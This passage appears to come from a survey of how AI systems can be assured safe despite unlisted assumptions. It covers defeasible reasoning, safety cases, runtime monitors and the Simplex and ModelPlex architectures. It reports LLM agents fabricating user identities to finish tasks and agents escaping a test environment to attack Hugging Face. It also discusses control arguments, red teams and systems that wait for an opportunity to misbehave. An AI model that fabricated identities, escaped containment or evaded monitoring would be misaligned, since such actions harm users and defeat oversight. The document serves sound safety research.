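With ε = 0.0001 and a thousand steps, this is about 0.90. With ε = 0.001, it is about 0.37, although the proof is the same. The proof does not supply ε, just as it does not supply the residual probability. Critics doubt that anyone can make ε small enough, or even estimate it, in an open environment such as a city.

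Dalrymple, the first author, concedes that in practice nobody will know enough about the world to prove that no unfortunate coincidence will lead to a catastrophe. The most one can expect is a guaranteed limit on the probability of catastrophe, which a program could calculate by probabilistic model checking. Such limits are a reasonable goal, and engineers of aircraft and power stations accept them. But the limit is also relative to the model. It accounts for the chance that two listed faults occur together, but not for a coincidence involving something the model omits.

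Dalrymple's own version of the approach is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. It would have experts write the model and the specification with help from AI, while a more powerful AI system works in isolation on a limited task for a limited period. The system's plan could leave isolation only with a proof that a separate, verified program has checked. The model would represent human decisions with sets of probabilities, as in infra-Bayesianism. Dalrymple has described the programme as a research agenda, not something engineers already know how to build, and once put its chance of working in time at about 30%.

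### Proofs about the plans of language-model agents

Many planning agents now use a language model to choose their actions, such as searching a database or sending a payment. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on how to specify, verify and enforce the safety of such agents. They found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks. Their search was not exhaustive, and when they repeated it in September 2026, they found ten relevant studies they had missed.

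Researchers used model checking on plans of 5 to 30 actions. That is enough for a simple errand, but repairing a large program may take hundreds of actions, and none of the 38 studies reported model checking on plans that long.

A workflow graph is a diagram, fixed before the agent starts, of which steps may follow which. A tool called AgentProof checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. Its developers tried it on 18 workflows and found structural defects in 27% of them, while 55% failed a rule about human approval. These faults are worth finding, but the guarantee covers only what the graph contains. If a node stands for a call to a payment service, the tool can prove that approval comes before the call, but not that the service will charge the right customer. Most deployed agents also plan as they go, so there is no complete graph to check in advance.

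An alternative is to check each action just before the agent takes it, but safe steps do not necessarily add up to a successful plan. In one study that Dantas and colleagues describe, a program blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling customers' transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they made up user identities when they had no legitimate way to proceed. The study used only two models, and nobody has replicated its figures.

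Before anyone can prove anything about a plan, someone has to translate the task and the safety rules into a formal language, and developers increasingly leave this to a language model as well. The usual choice is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which specifies the objects, the starting state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of each action. On a benchmark called Planetarium, GPT-4o produced PDDL problems with correct syntax 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning, so about seven in ten were well formed but wrong. The best specially trained model got 34.2% right. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better. Dantas and colleagues give this evidence their lowest certainty rating, as they do for seven of the nine main claims they assess.

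Between 44.4% and 86.1% of translations into temporal logic reportedly had the right meaning, depending on how the system handled ambiguity. Some systems ask the user to clarify unclear sentences, and others break a long requirement into parts and translate each one. Both methods reduce errors without eliminating them. In a new field of application, there is also no correct translation to compare the result with.

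A wrong translation can easily pass unnoticed. Suppose a manager's rule is that the agent must get a supervisor's approval before it deletes a customer's record. A translator might turn this into a formula that means "no deletion happens until an approval has happened". The agent then plans to get approval to delete one record, delete it, and then delete a second record. An approval comes before both deletions, so the plan satisfies the formula and a model checker correctly reports no violation. But the manager meant that each deletion needs its own approval.

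## Arguing for safety and searching for reasons to doubt it

Anyone who compared the formula with the manager's rule could have objected that the two differ, and that objection should have stopped the plan, even though the model checker made no mistake about the rule. Such an objection is a *defeater*, a reason to doubt a claim or to doubt that the evidence supports it.

One response to the qualification problem builds the whole safety argument around defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its conclusion. No argument about the world is conclusive, so supporters of this approach want safety arguments to be openly *defeasible*, meaning that people may rely on the conclusion for now but may have to withdraw it when they learn more. They also want someone to search for anything that would force people to withdraw it. Default logic already lets a program withdraw a conclusion when an obstacle turns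 up, but it doesn't require anyone to look for obstacles.

### Two kinds of defeater

John Pollock, a philosopher who also wrote planning programs, distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters. Let P be a reason to believe Q. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe Q is false. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that P supports Q in this case, and it leaves open whether Q is true.

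Pollock, in *The Need for an Epistemology*, imagines a Mars rover that has learned to recognise soft ground, in which it would get stuck, partly by its colour. Late in the day, the ground ahead looks red, which suggests that it is soft. If the rover had a scoop and found that the soil in it was grey, it would have a rebutting defeater for the belief that the ground is red. If it notices instead that the setting sun makes everything look redder, it has an undercutting defeater. The ground may still be red, but the camera image no longer helps to settle whether it is.

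The next step depends on the kind of defeater. With a rebutting defeater, two pieces of evidence conflict and someone has to weigh them. With an undercutting defeater, there may be nothing to weigh, so the safety argument for the rover needs new evidence. An undercutting defeater can weaken a safety argument without showing any danger, and people who defend the argument sometimes dismiss it for that reason. But if the collision tests used the wrong sensor, they are not good evidence that the rover will avoid people, even if nobody has shown that it will hit anyone.

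The rover could in principle avoid defeaters by storing the probability of soft ground for every combination of image, time of day and weather. Pollock calculated that even a 10 by 10 pixel image with three colours per pixel has 300 variables. If each has just two values, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, compared with an estimated 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe. He therefore wanted the rover to trust its image unless it has a particular reason not to. Current neural networks estimate probabilities from far larger images without storing such a table, so his calculation is a stronger argument against the table than against using probabilities. The rover would still need some way to notice that the sunset has made its estimate unreliable.

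### Plans that interfere with themselves

Pollock's *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents* argues that a planning agent needs defeasible reasoning. The argument starts from how people plan. They find an action that would achieve the goal in certain circumstances, then plan how to bring those circumstances about, and so on back to the present. Usually several circumstances must hold at once. Lighting a fire by striking a match, for example, requires a match and tinder. A single action rarely supplies both, so the planner makes a separate plan for each and merges the two.

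The merged plan may fail even if each part works alone. Suppose there is only one match, and the plan for getting tinder is to strike a match in a dark shed and look around. The search for tinder then uses up the match. Pollock calls this destructive interference. One step of the plan undoes the result of another step before the plan has used that result.

A planner that detects interference can often repair it. If a hospital robot has to mop a corridor and carry medicine along it, and mopping makes the floor slippery, the planner can put the delivery first. If only soapy water makes the floor slippery, the planner can instead add a step to fill the robot's bucket with plain water. Planning researchers call this second repair "confrontation" because the added step prevents the condition under which mopping would make the floor slippery.

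Conventional planning programs check for interference before they propose a merged plan, which they can do because a person has given them a table of every action's effects. An agent in an open environment, where nobody fully knows the objects, events and other agents in advance, has no such table. It has to work out the effects of its actions by reasoning, and sometimes by observation, such as going into the next room to look.

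Pollock argues that such an agent can never be sure of finishing its check for interference. Even if it reasons only by deduction, a program can list its conclusions but cannot always determine whether a given statement is among them. A long enough search will find any interference that follows from what the agent knows, but if a search has found nothing so far, the agent cannot in general tell whether a longer search would find one.

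He also proved a theorem that applies to every planning program, however it searches. If a program can list the true statements about what actions achieve, but no program can decide which statements are true, then no program can list exactly the correct pairs of problem and plan. In a simplified case, there is an endless series of actions A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, each of which achieves a goal H. The problem is to achieve both H and another goal G, which is already true. The plan "do Aᵢ" is correct exactly when Aᵢ does not make G false, so a program that listed all the correct plans would list all the actions that keep G true. By assumption, another program can list the actions that make G false. If both programs ran side by side, every action would eventually appear on one list or the other, which would decide whether it makes G false. Since no program can decide that, no program can list all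 and only the correct plans.

The agent therefore has to assume that its merged plan is free of interference, keep looking for interference, and go ahead if it has found none when the time comes to act. Pollock built a planner that works this way on top of OSCAR, his general system for defeasible reasoning. In *Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans*, Pollock (1998) writes that whenever such a reasoner draws a defeasible conclusion, it must also "adopt interest in finding defeaters". He argued that an agent that insisted on certainty could never carry out any of its plans, in reply to the objection that acting on the assumption is a leap of faith and that a more rational agent would wait.

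Despite the theorem, complete checks are possible if a designer confines the agent to a model in which interference is computable, and Pollock accepts that conventional planners work in narrow settings where people supply all the relevant knowledge. Outside such settings, his argument does not determine how long the agent should search for interference, which matters for safety. The agent stops searching when it is time to act, whether it has searched for a second or a week, and whether it plans to light a fire or move a patient. A safety argument has to justify the amount of searching by the harm that undiscovered interference could do.

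Conditions outside the plan can also defeat it. In Pollock's *Planning Agents*, a man's usual way of feeding his cat fails if the cat is chasing a mouse or has been scared by the dishwasher. Pollock thought plans fail much more often because the planner's beliefs are incomplete than because those beliefs are false. People cope by considering only the exceptions they think likely and the effects that matter at the time. The slight weight a cat gains from a meal normally doesn't matter, but it does if the cat is balanced on a board that will collapse under any more weight. A fixed checklist would either leave out the cat's weight or include so many similar effects that nobody could get through it.

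### Which arguments stand

A search for defeaters usually turns up objections to the objections as well. Suppose a robot is about to set off down a corridor, and its designers have given it four arguments:

- A: The route is safe.
- B: Something may be blocking the route.
- C: The scanner shows that the route is clear.
- D: The scanner cannot see glass.

B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C. D is an undercutting defeater, since it does not imply that there is any glass in the corridor. To evaluate the arguments, the robot accepts an argument once it has rejected everything that attacks it, and rejects an argument once it has accepted something that attacks it:

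1. Nothing attacks D, so the robot accepts D.
2. D attacks C, so the robot rejects C.
3. C was the only argument against B, so the robot accepts B.
4. B attacks A, so the robot rejects A.

Before anyone thought of D, nothing attacked C, so the robot would have accepted C, rejected B and accepted A. A fact about the scanner has therefore reversed the verdict on the route, although nobody has learned anything new about the route. When the robot rejects A, it stops treating the route as safe but does not conclude that the route is dangerous.

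New evidence can restore A. If engineers add a glass-detecting ultrasonic sensor to the scanner, D is no longer true. The robot can then accept C again, reject B and go, provided that the improved scanner still shows a clear route. Evidence unrelated to the scanner can also restore A. If a porter has just walked the length of the corridor and found it clear, his report attacks B directly, so the robot can accept A while still rejecting C. The porter's report can also be defeated, for example if somebody left a trolley in the corridor after he passed.

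The procedure gets stuck if two arguments attack each other. For example, a camera may show that a fire door is closed while the door's switch indicates it is open. The definitions that Vo and Foo (2011) use in *Reasoning about Action*, taken from earlier work by Andrei Bondarenko and others, also cover such cases. Leaving aside a technical condition, a set of arguments is *conflict-free* if it does not attack itself. It is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and attacks everything that attacks it. It is *stable* if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it.

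In the corridor example, the set {B, D} is both admissible and stable. The set {A, C} is conflict-free, and C defends A against B, but neither A nor C attacks D, so the set is not admissible. In the fire door example, the camera's evidence and the switch's evidence attack each other, so each forms an admissible set on its own.

The robot then needs a policy for choosing between admissible sets. In *Planning with Incomplete Information*, Kakas, Miller and Toni distinguish *credulous* conclusions, which follow from at least one of the largest admissible sets, from *sceptical* ones, which follow from all of them. A credulous robot could believe whichever reading suits its plan. A sceptical robot draws no conclusion about the door, so it cannot rely on the door being closed when it argues for safety.

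Under the rules so far, a far-fetched objection defeats an argument as completely as a serious one. Kakas and colleagues solve part of this problem by giving some rules priority over others, so the mere assumption that a car has petrol cannot override a record that someone emptied the tank. Priorities do not help when an argument is missing. If nobody at the hospital knows that the scanner cannot detect glass, the robot accepts A even though every step of the evaluation is correct.

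### One assumption for everything unlisted

Vo and Foo apply argumentation to the qualification problem itself. Their rules list the main preconditions of an action and add one assumption, AQ, which has the same role as "nothing is abnormal" in default reasoning. Any exception that becomes known is an argument against AQ.

There is a separate AQ for each fact that an action might change. Vo and Foo criticise earlier accounts, including Thielscher's, because they cover only whether the action as a whole is possible. If someone shoots at a man in a bullet-proof jacket, the man survives, but the shot still makes a noise and empties the cartridge. In another of their examples, taken from Doherty and Kvarnström, a passenger with a ticket is waiting at the gate. He would normally be able to board, but he put a gun in his pocket at home, so his attempt fails and gets him arrested. This matters for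 any claim that a plan does no harm, because a failed step may still have serious effects.

Because AQ is an explicit assumption, the program can accept it for one effect and reject it for another. But the method does not find exceptions that default reasoning would miss. According to Vo and Foo, stable sets reproduce the results of default logic and, in many cases, of circumscription. The program can attack AQ only with sentences it can derive from its knowledge base.

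The planner that Kakas and colleagues propose uses attacks to improve its plans. It starts with a *weak* plan, which works if certain assumptions are true. For example, turning on a car's engine is a weak plan for getting it to run when there may be no petrol in the tank. The absence of petrol is an attack on that plan, and the planner can counter it by adding an earlier step to fill the tank. Kakas and colleagues call a plan *safe* once it is conformant, meaning that it works whatever the missing facts turn out to be.

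In another of their examples, one injection protects people with blood type O and another protects everyone else. The planner doesn't know the patient's blood type and can't change it, so it gives both injections. The patient is protected either way, and the plan is safe by their definition. A doctor would first ask whether the wrong injection does any harm. The example has no term for that harm, so the planner has answered every attack it could construct, but it could not construct the most obvious one.

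### A safety case for a delivery robot

Engineers were writing safety cases for systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants long before anyone proposed them for AI. Each case breaks one large claim into smaller ones until each is small enough to support with evidence. It also states the context in which the large claim applies.

Take a robot that carries medicine from a hospital's pharmacy to one ward. The context is a single corridor with a dry floor, between seven in the morning and seven in the evening, at no more than 1 m/s. The main claim is that the robot is acceptably unlikely to injure anyone on these trips. A short safety case might look like this:

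| Claim | Evidence | Where the qualification problem enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The robot detects any person or object in its path from 2 m away | 3,000 trials without a miss | The trials contain only objects that somebody thought of using |
| 2. It stops within 0.5 m of detecting something | A proof from its speed, reaction time and braking, with brake tests | The proof assumes a dry floor and sound brakes |
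| 3. It is harmless when it stands still | A safety officer's inspection of the corridor | The corridor may change after the inspection |
| 4. It has no other way of injuring anyone | A two-day workshop on hazards | Nobody can list everything this claim excludes |

Claim 2 uses the stopping distance from the proofs about vehicles. With a reaction time of 0.2 s and braking of 2 m/s², the robot stops in 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 m. For claim 1, the engineers can use the zero-failure bound to say that the robot misses fewer than one object in a thousand, as long as the objects in the corridor resemble those in the trials.

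The main claim does not follow from claims 1 to 3 alone, because the robot's battery might catch fire or the medicine might leak. Claim 4 fills this gap, as "and so on" does in the rule about driving to the airport. The safety case does not make claim 4 easier to prove, but a reviewer can see that the argument needs it and ask who attended the workshop and what they considered.

Nothing in the table applies if a night porter sends the robot out at two in the morning, so the hospital must also show that this will not happen or that someone will stop it. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe the more general problem of an open environment, which they call an "open context". They warn that the resulting gap between what people intend and what they specify reduces confidence that the statements in a safety case reflect how safe the system is.

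*Eliminative argumentation* is a method for organising the search for such gaps. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. For each part of the case, engineers write down the reasons for doubt and then try to remove them with evidence. Confidence grows as they remove doubts, an idea that goes back to Francis Bacon. They record this confidence as a pair of numbers, such as 3|4 when they have removed three of four doubts. The method also adds a third kind of defeater to Pollock's two, the *undermining* defeater, which is a reason to doubt the evidence itself.

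For the delivery robot, the record might contain these four:

- Someone might push a bed round a blind corner into the stationary robot, which rebuts claim 3. The hospital moves the route so that it avoids the corner.
- The scanner cannot see glass, which undercuts the step from the trials to claim 1. Engineers add an ultrasonic sensor and repeat the trials with glass objects.
- The brake tests used an earlier type of wheel, which undermines the evidence for claim 2. Engineers repeat the tests.
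- No cleaner came to the workshop, which undercuts the support for claim 4. Nobody has done anything about this yet.

The score is 3|4. If a visitor then points out that the corridor's lights sometimes fail, it drops to 3|5, even though the robot is no more dangerous than before and the hospital knows more about it. A team that stopped looking after three doubts and removed them all would score a perfect 3|3. The scores are useful for tracking progress through a given list, but a manager who rewarded high scores would encourage short lists. A missing cleaner and a scanner that cannot detect glass also carry equal weight in the score.

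*Assurance 2.0*, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, calls an argument *indefeasible* if the people responsible can be confident that no remaining defeater would change the decision that the safety case supports. An indefeasible argument may still contain doubts. Suppose the hospital will use the robot if it injures someone on fewer than one trip in 100,000, and the estimate is one in a million. A doubt about the brakes that could at most double the estimate would not change the decision, so the hospital can record it without resolving it. If the problem with glass could raise the estimate to one in 10,000, someone has to resolve it before the hospital uses the robot.

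This standard is better than a count because it gives a reason to stop. Assessors can often apply it to known doubts with arithmetic. But the remaining defeaters include any that nobody has found, which arithmetic can't cover, so the assessors have to judge whether the search was good enough that anything it missed would be minor. This is much like choosing a residual probability, except that the answer is yes or no.

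### Safety cases for advanced AI

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) described how a developer could argue that an advanced AI system will not cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe stays below a set limit, for example 0.1%, throughout the deployment. The developer first describes the whole system, including the people and ordinary software around the AI models, and lists the unacceptable outcomes. The developer then states assumptions about the setting, for example that companies allowed to adapt the model will follow the terms of service. Next, the developer assesses each part of the system alone and, finally, the ways the parts could cause harm together. A flow chart shows how the claims fit together, and the developer can assign each claim a probability.

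Clymer and colleagues group the arguments for safety into four types, and unknown defeaters pose a different problem for each. An *inability* argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists strategies that could lead to catastrophe and designs tasks no harder than those strategies. If the system fails the tasks even after training on them, it presumably could not carry out the strategies either. A *control* argument is similar but depends on restrictions such as monitoring.

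Both depend on the red team's list. Clymer and colleagues therefore include a premise that the red team is good enough at finding such strategies, compared with the users and the AI systems themselves. This improves on an unexplained list because it makes the quality of the search a claim that others can dispute. They concede that the premise could be hard to justify. For instance, users may connect a model to other software that makes it more capable in ways the red team did not try. The premise also becomes less plausible as AI systems improve, since a system that plans better than the red team may find strategies the red team missed.

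A *trustworthiness* argument claims that the system could cause a catastrophe but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend. The difficulty is what Clymer and colleagues call black swans, rare inputs that make the system misbehave badly. If one input in 100,000 has this effect, evaluators who try 10,000 random inputs have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, yet they should expect about a hundred failures in ten million inputs after release. Developers could try to show that only a system deliberately waiting for an opportunity would behave so badly, and that theirs is not doing this. They could also try to detect whether the system internally represents its actions as harmful. According to Clymer and colleagues, both approaches will probably require fundamental research advances.

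The remaining type of argument is *deference*, which relies on AI advisers' judgment that another system is safe. They might find defeaters that people would miss. But the developer then needs a trustworthiness argument about the advisers, and that argument faces the same difficulty with rare inputs.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, set out to rethink the foundations of safety cases for the most capable AI systems. By then developers had begun to propose such cases for their own work. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, the documentation would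 amount to a safety case. OpenAI called this "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in new ways at each level of capability.

The proposal came two months after agents built on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines ask developers to review training data by hand, attack their own test environments to find gaps, keep records that agents cannot alter, and pause a run automatically when monitoring detects serious misbehaviour. They cover only training, not later use of a model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure this would be enough but thought full implementation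 would put developers far ahead of current practice.

By November, OpenAI said it had already introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment, reach the internet or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. This is a search for defeaters by models about as capable as the systems under test. But the reviewers OpenAI names are its own advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the account does not show that anyone outside the organisation has to agree.

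### What an empty list of doubts is worth

Critics of safety cases object that people tend to miss defeaters they aren't looking for. The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and they know best the hazards they have already dealt with. Clymer and colleagues cite Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who pointed out in 2011 that safety arguments often leave out important threats and that evaluators may not notice. They also cite Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into a British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that many of the people involved in writing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

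An empty list of doubts can therefore mean very different things. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a system has a serious flaw. If a careful search would find such a flaw nine times out of ten and finds nothing, the chance of a flaw drops to

0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.04

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a safety argument overlooks a condition that would defeat it. If a careless search would find such a condition only one time in ten, finding none lowers that chance to about 28%. The search's report may look identical to one from a careful search that found none.

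The usual answer is to have independent reviewers look for reasons to doubt the safety case. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, and that evaluators read it alongside the safety case. The term comes from Haddon-Cave, who wanted assessors to concentrate on what could go wrong. The two sides would argue over several rounds, and regulators would pay for at least as much expert work on the risk case as the developer puts into the safety case. This gives the outside experts a reason to look for awkward defeaters, but it does not help much if they have the same training as the developers and overlook the same things.

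A record of the search lets readers judge how much confidence an empty list justifies. The record would state who searched, for how long, by what methods and with what results, including the doubts that turned out to be harmless. It can also support an estimate of what the search missed. Suppose two reviewers work separately, and the first finds twelve defeaters and the second finds ten, with six in common. The first reviewer has found six of the second reviewer's ten, so she has probably found about 60% of all the defeaters, which puts the total at about twenty. Together the reviewers have found sixteen, so about four remain undiscovered.

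This method, which ecologists use to count fish, assumes that every defeater is about equally easy to find and that the reviewers work independently. But reviewers, like separate teams of programmers, probably overlook the same difficult cases. Their findings then overlap more than the method assumes, so the estimate of how many defeaters remain is too low. A defeater that neither reviewer has the concepts to recognise doesn't affect the calculation.

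The search can also continue after deployment. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether the safety case still holds and to withdraw approval immediately if it does not, because users may discover new ways to make a system misbehave and the system may learn. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that the tests before deployment had not caught. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

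Revision worked in that case because the model had a limited number of internal users and somebody noticed the failures in time to stop. A hospital can likewise correct its safety case after the robot bumps into a glass door, if someone reports it. But finding defeaters beforehand is necessary when the first failure could be a catastrophe, and safety cases for advanced AI are supposed to rule out catastrophes.

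## Monitoring the assumptions while the plan runs

Some defeaters arise only after the reviewers have met. If a porter leaves a trolley in the corridor ten minutes after the robot sets out, the reviewers could not have found it, but the robot can when it reaches the corridor. Supporters of monitoring argue that an agent can often check an assumption in time to act, even if nobody could have proved it in advance.

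Monitoring can also detect a failed assumption when nobody has listed the cause. A hospital floor may become slippery because of polish, a burst pipe or spilt soup. If the robot compares how far its wheels have turned with how far it has moved, it can detect slipping even if its designers didn't think of every cause.

### The monitoring loop

Before the plan starts, somebody has to attach each assumption to the steps that rely on it and decide which observation would contradict it. For a robot that takes medicine to a ward upstairs, part of the result might look like this:

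| Step | Assumption | Contrary observation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lift | The lift is working | The doors stay shut for a minute after the call | Replan with the other lift |
| Follow the corridor | The floor gives enough grip | The wheels turn further than the robot moves | Stop and call for help |
| Hand over the medicine | A nurse is at the desk | Nobody enters a code | Lock the drawer and wait |

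While the plan runs, the robot repeatedly observes its surroundings, checks its observations against the assumptions behind the current and remaining steps, and then continues, replans or takes the fallback. Once it has left the lift, a fault there no longer affects the delivery, so the robot can ignore the fault until the return trip.

Whether the robot should replan or use the fallback depends on how much of the model is still credible. If a lift breaks, the robot can still use the rest of the model to plan another route. Slipping wheels, however, cast doubt on every prediction of where the robot will stop, including those a new plan would need.

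Waiting until a step begins to check its assumptions may be too late. In *Improving plan execution robustness through capability aware maintenance of plans*, White, Tate and Rovatsos (2017) describe a truck on its way from A to M when flooding threatens the last road, from F to M. If the truck carries on to F and fails there, it has to backtrack a long way. Their agents therefore keep estimating how likely each remaining action is to succeed, and they change the plan when an estimate falls too low, even if every precondition still holds. For example, a partly flooded road is still open but gets a lower estimate. White and colleagues added these estimates because preconditions that excluded every cause of failure would make actions virtually unusable.

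The agent can rate a whole plan by its worst action or by an average. If five roads have estimates of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.95, the minimum is 0.4, but the average is 0.83, which hides the bad road. In trials on a logistics problem, agents that used these ratings achieved more goals than agents that replanned only after a failure, provided that failures could do lasting damage. But programmers have to supply the estimates for basic actions from past records or their own knowledge, so the estimates don't account for dangers missing from both.

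### A simple controller in reserve

The *Simplex architecture*, which Seto and colleagues described in 1998, lets engineers use a complex controller that they cannot verify. The complex controller normally runs the system, and a monitor checks its commands. If a command would lead to a state from which a simple, trusted controller could no longer keep the system safe, that controller takes over. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety uses the same arrangement for cars.

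The main difficulty is deciding when to switch. The delivery robot needs 0.45 m to stop from 1 m/s. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.1 m before the next check, so the simple controller has to take over when the clear space ahead falls below 0.55 m. If the threshold were 0.45 m, the robot could have 0.46 m of clear space at one check and 0.36 m at the next, which is too little to stop.

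An agent that relies on a simple controller in this way must also give up every plan that passes through a state the simple controller cannot handle, even if the complex controller would handle it well.

Designers can also restrict a system to declared operating conditions, which the car industry calls an operational design domain. The delivery robot's safety case, for example, restricts it to a single corridor, a dry floor and fixed hours. These restrictions turn some assumptions about the world into rules about when to use the robot. A clock and a map are enough to enforce the rules about time and place. The rule about the floor is harder to enforce because it requires detecting whether the floor is wet, and cars have the same difficulty detecting ice.

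Conditions can also change halfway through a trip. If the floor gets wet while the robot is in the corridor, the robot is already outside its declared conditions when it needs its fallback, so the fallback has to work on a wet floor too.

### Testing whether the proof still applies

A proof about a model applies to the real system only while the system behaves like the model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) turns this condition into a test that a computer can run during operation.

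Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. Let x be the water level, m the maximum level and f the flow that the controller chooses, with negative values for draining. The controller measures the level and sets the flow at least once every ε seconds. The model allows any flow that satisfies

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

Between measurements, the level changes at the rate f. After t ≤ ε seconds, the level is x + f·t, which is at most x + (m − x) = m. So the tank cannot overflow before the controller's next turn. The same holds on every turn, so the tank never overflows in the model.

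Now suppose that a real tank had level x at the last measurement and has level x⁺ at this one, t⁺ seconds later, and that the controller had set the flow to f⁺. ModelPlex derives from the verified model the conditions under which these numbers could come from one step of the model:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε
x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺
x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

If they all hold, the real tank has taken a step that the model allows. The proof shows that every such step leads from a safe state to a safe state, so the tank is still safe. If one of them fails, the tank may still be safe, but the proof no longer covers it, and the fallback takes over.

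Say the tank holds 100 litres, the last measurement was 90, and the controller let in 0.5 litres per second for two seconds. The model predicts 91 litres. If the gauge shows 91.2, the test fails even though the tank is still 8.8 litres short of full. The extra water may be rain coming in through a cracked lid, and the test detects it even if nobody considered that possibility.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex monitors with those in Simplex. Both kinds guard against bad commands from an unverified controller. ModelPlex also checks the physical part of the model, and each of its tests comes with a proof that it is correct.

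Mitsch and Platzer use separate tests for commands and for physical behaviour. In their simulation of the tank, the controller chose too high a flow after four seconds. The test for commands rejected it before it reached the valves, and the fallback drained the tank. At twelve seconds, a small unexpected inflow began. The test for physical behaviour detected it at the next measurement, two seconds later, and the fallback kept the tank from overflowing. A monitor that checked only the controller's commands would have missed the inflow.

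Real gauges and valves are never exact, so a test that demanded exact agreement would trigger the fallback constantly. The designers can put the expected errors into the model. Suppose the gauge may be wrong by up to u, water may flow in at up to d times the chosen rate, and the controller's clock may run slow by up to a fraction c. With x_s for the level the gauge shows, the largest safe flow is then

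f ≤ (1 − c)·(m − x_s − u)/(d·ε)

With a reading of 99 litres and measurements every two seconds, the exact model allows 0.5 litres per second. If u is 0.5 litres, d is 1.1 and c is 0.05, the limit drops to about 0.22. The model puts no limit on how fast the tank may drain, so it allows for a leak. A leak cannot make the tank overflow, but this proof does not cover any flooding a leak might cause in the room below.

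Mitsch and Platzer also derived tests from existing models of cruise control, speed limits and a ground robot that avoids collisions. Their faster program took between 0.3 and 23 seconds to derive each test of a controller's commands. The longest test had 163 arithmetic and logical operations, which a computer can evaluate quickly while the system runs. The paper shows the monitors running only on the simulated tank. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, later work produced verified executable programs for controllers, which reduces the risk that a software bug invalidates the proof's guarantee.

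Monitoring still relies on one assumption, that the world can depart only so far from the model between two measurements. If a pipe can burst and fill the tank in half a second, measuring every two seconds is too slow. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no guarantee is possible without such a limit.

Noisy sensors can also hide a slow departure from the model. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) considers an aircraft that measures another aircraft's speed, which is constant in the model. Suppose each measurement may be wrong by up to 0.1. Two measurements of the same speed can then differ by up to 0.2, so a test that compares only neighbouring measurements accepts the series 0.5, 0.65, 0.75. But the first measurement means the speed is at most 0.6, and the third means it is at least 0.65, so no constant speed fits both. A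 monitor can detect this without storing every old measurement by keeping the range of speeds that fit all the measurements so far.

### Assumptions about the driver

Many plans depend on what people will do. In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) verified a cruise-control agent whose surroundings include a human driver. The agent receives four facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. The most cautious model lets any of the sixteen combinations occur at any time.

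Ferrando and colleagues wanted to show that, once the car has believed the road is safe, it always eventually believes this again or brakes. With the cautious model, the model checker explored 4,906 states in about half an hour. They then assumed that the driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time, and accelerates only when it is safe, which rules out six of the sixteen combinations. This reduced the check to 1,677 states and a little over eight minutes.

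The assumptions matter more in another version of the agent, which never overrides the driver. In the cautious model the requirement is false, because a driver who keeps accelerating in a dangerous situation prevents the car from ever braking. With the two assumptions, the model checker proves the requirement, but that conclusion depends on drivers being sensible.

Ferrando and colleagues therefore generate a monitor from the same description of the environment that they use for the proof. They connected the agent to a motorway simulator and accelerated the simulated car when it was unsafe to do so, which meant it could crash. The monitor recorded an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration but did not intervene. During testing, developers can use such an error to identify which assumption to revise before they verify the agent again. After release, the monitor would have to respond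 to an error by triggering a fallback or handing control to a person.

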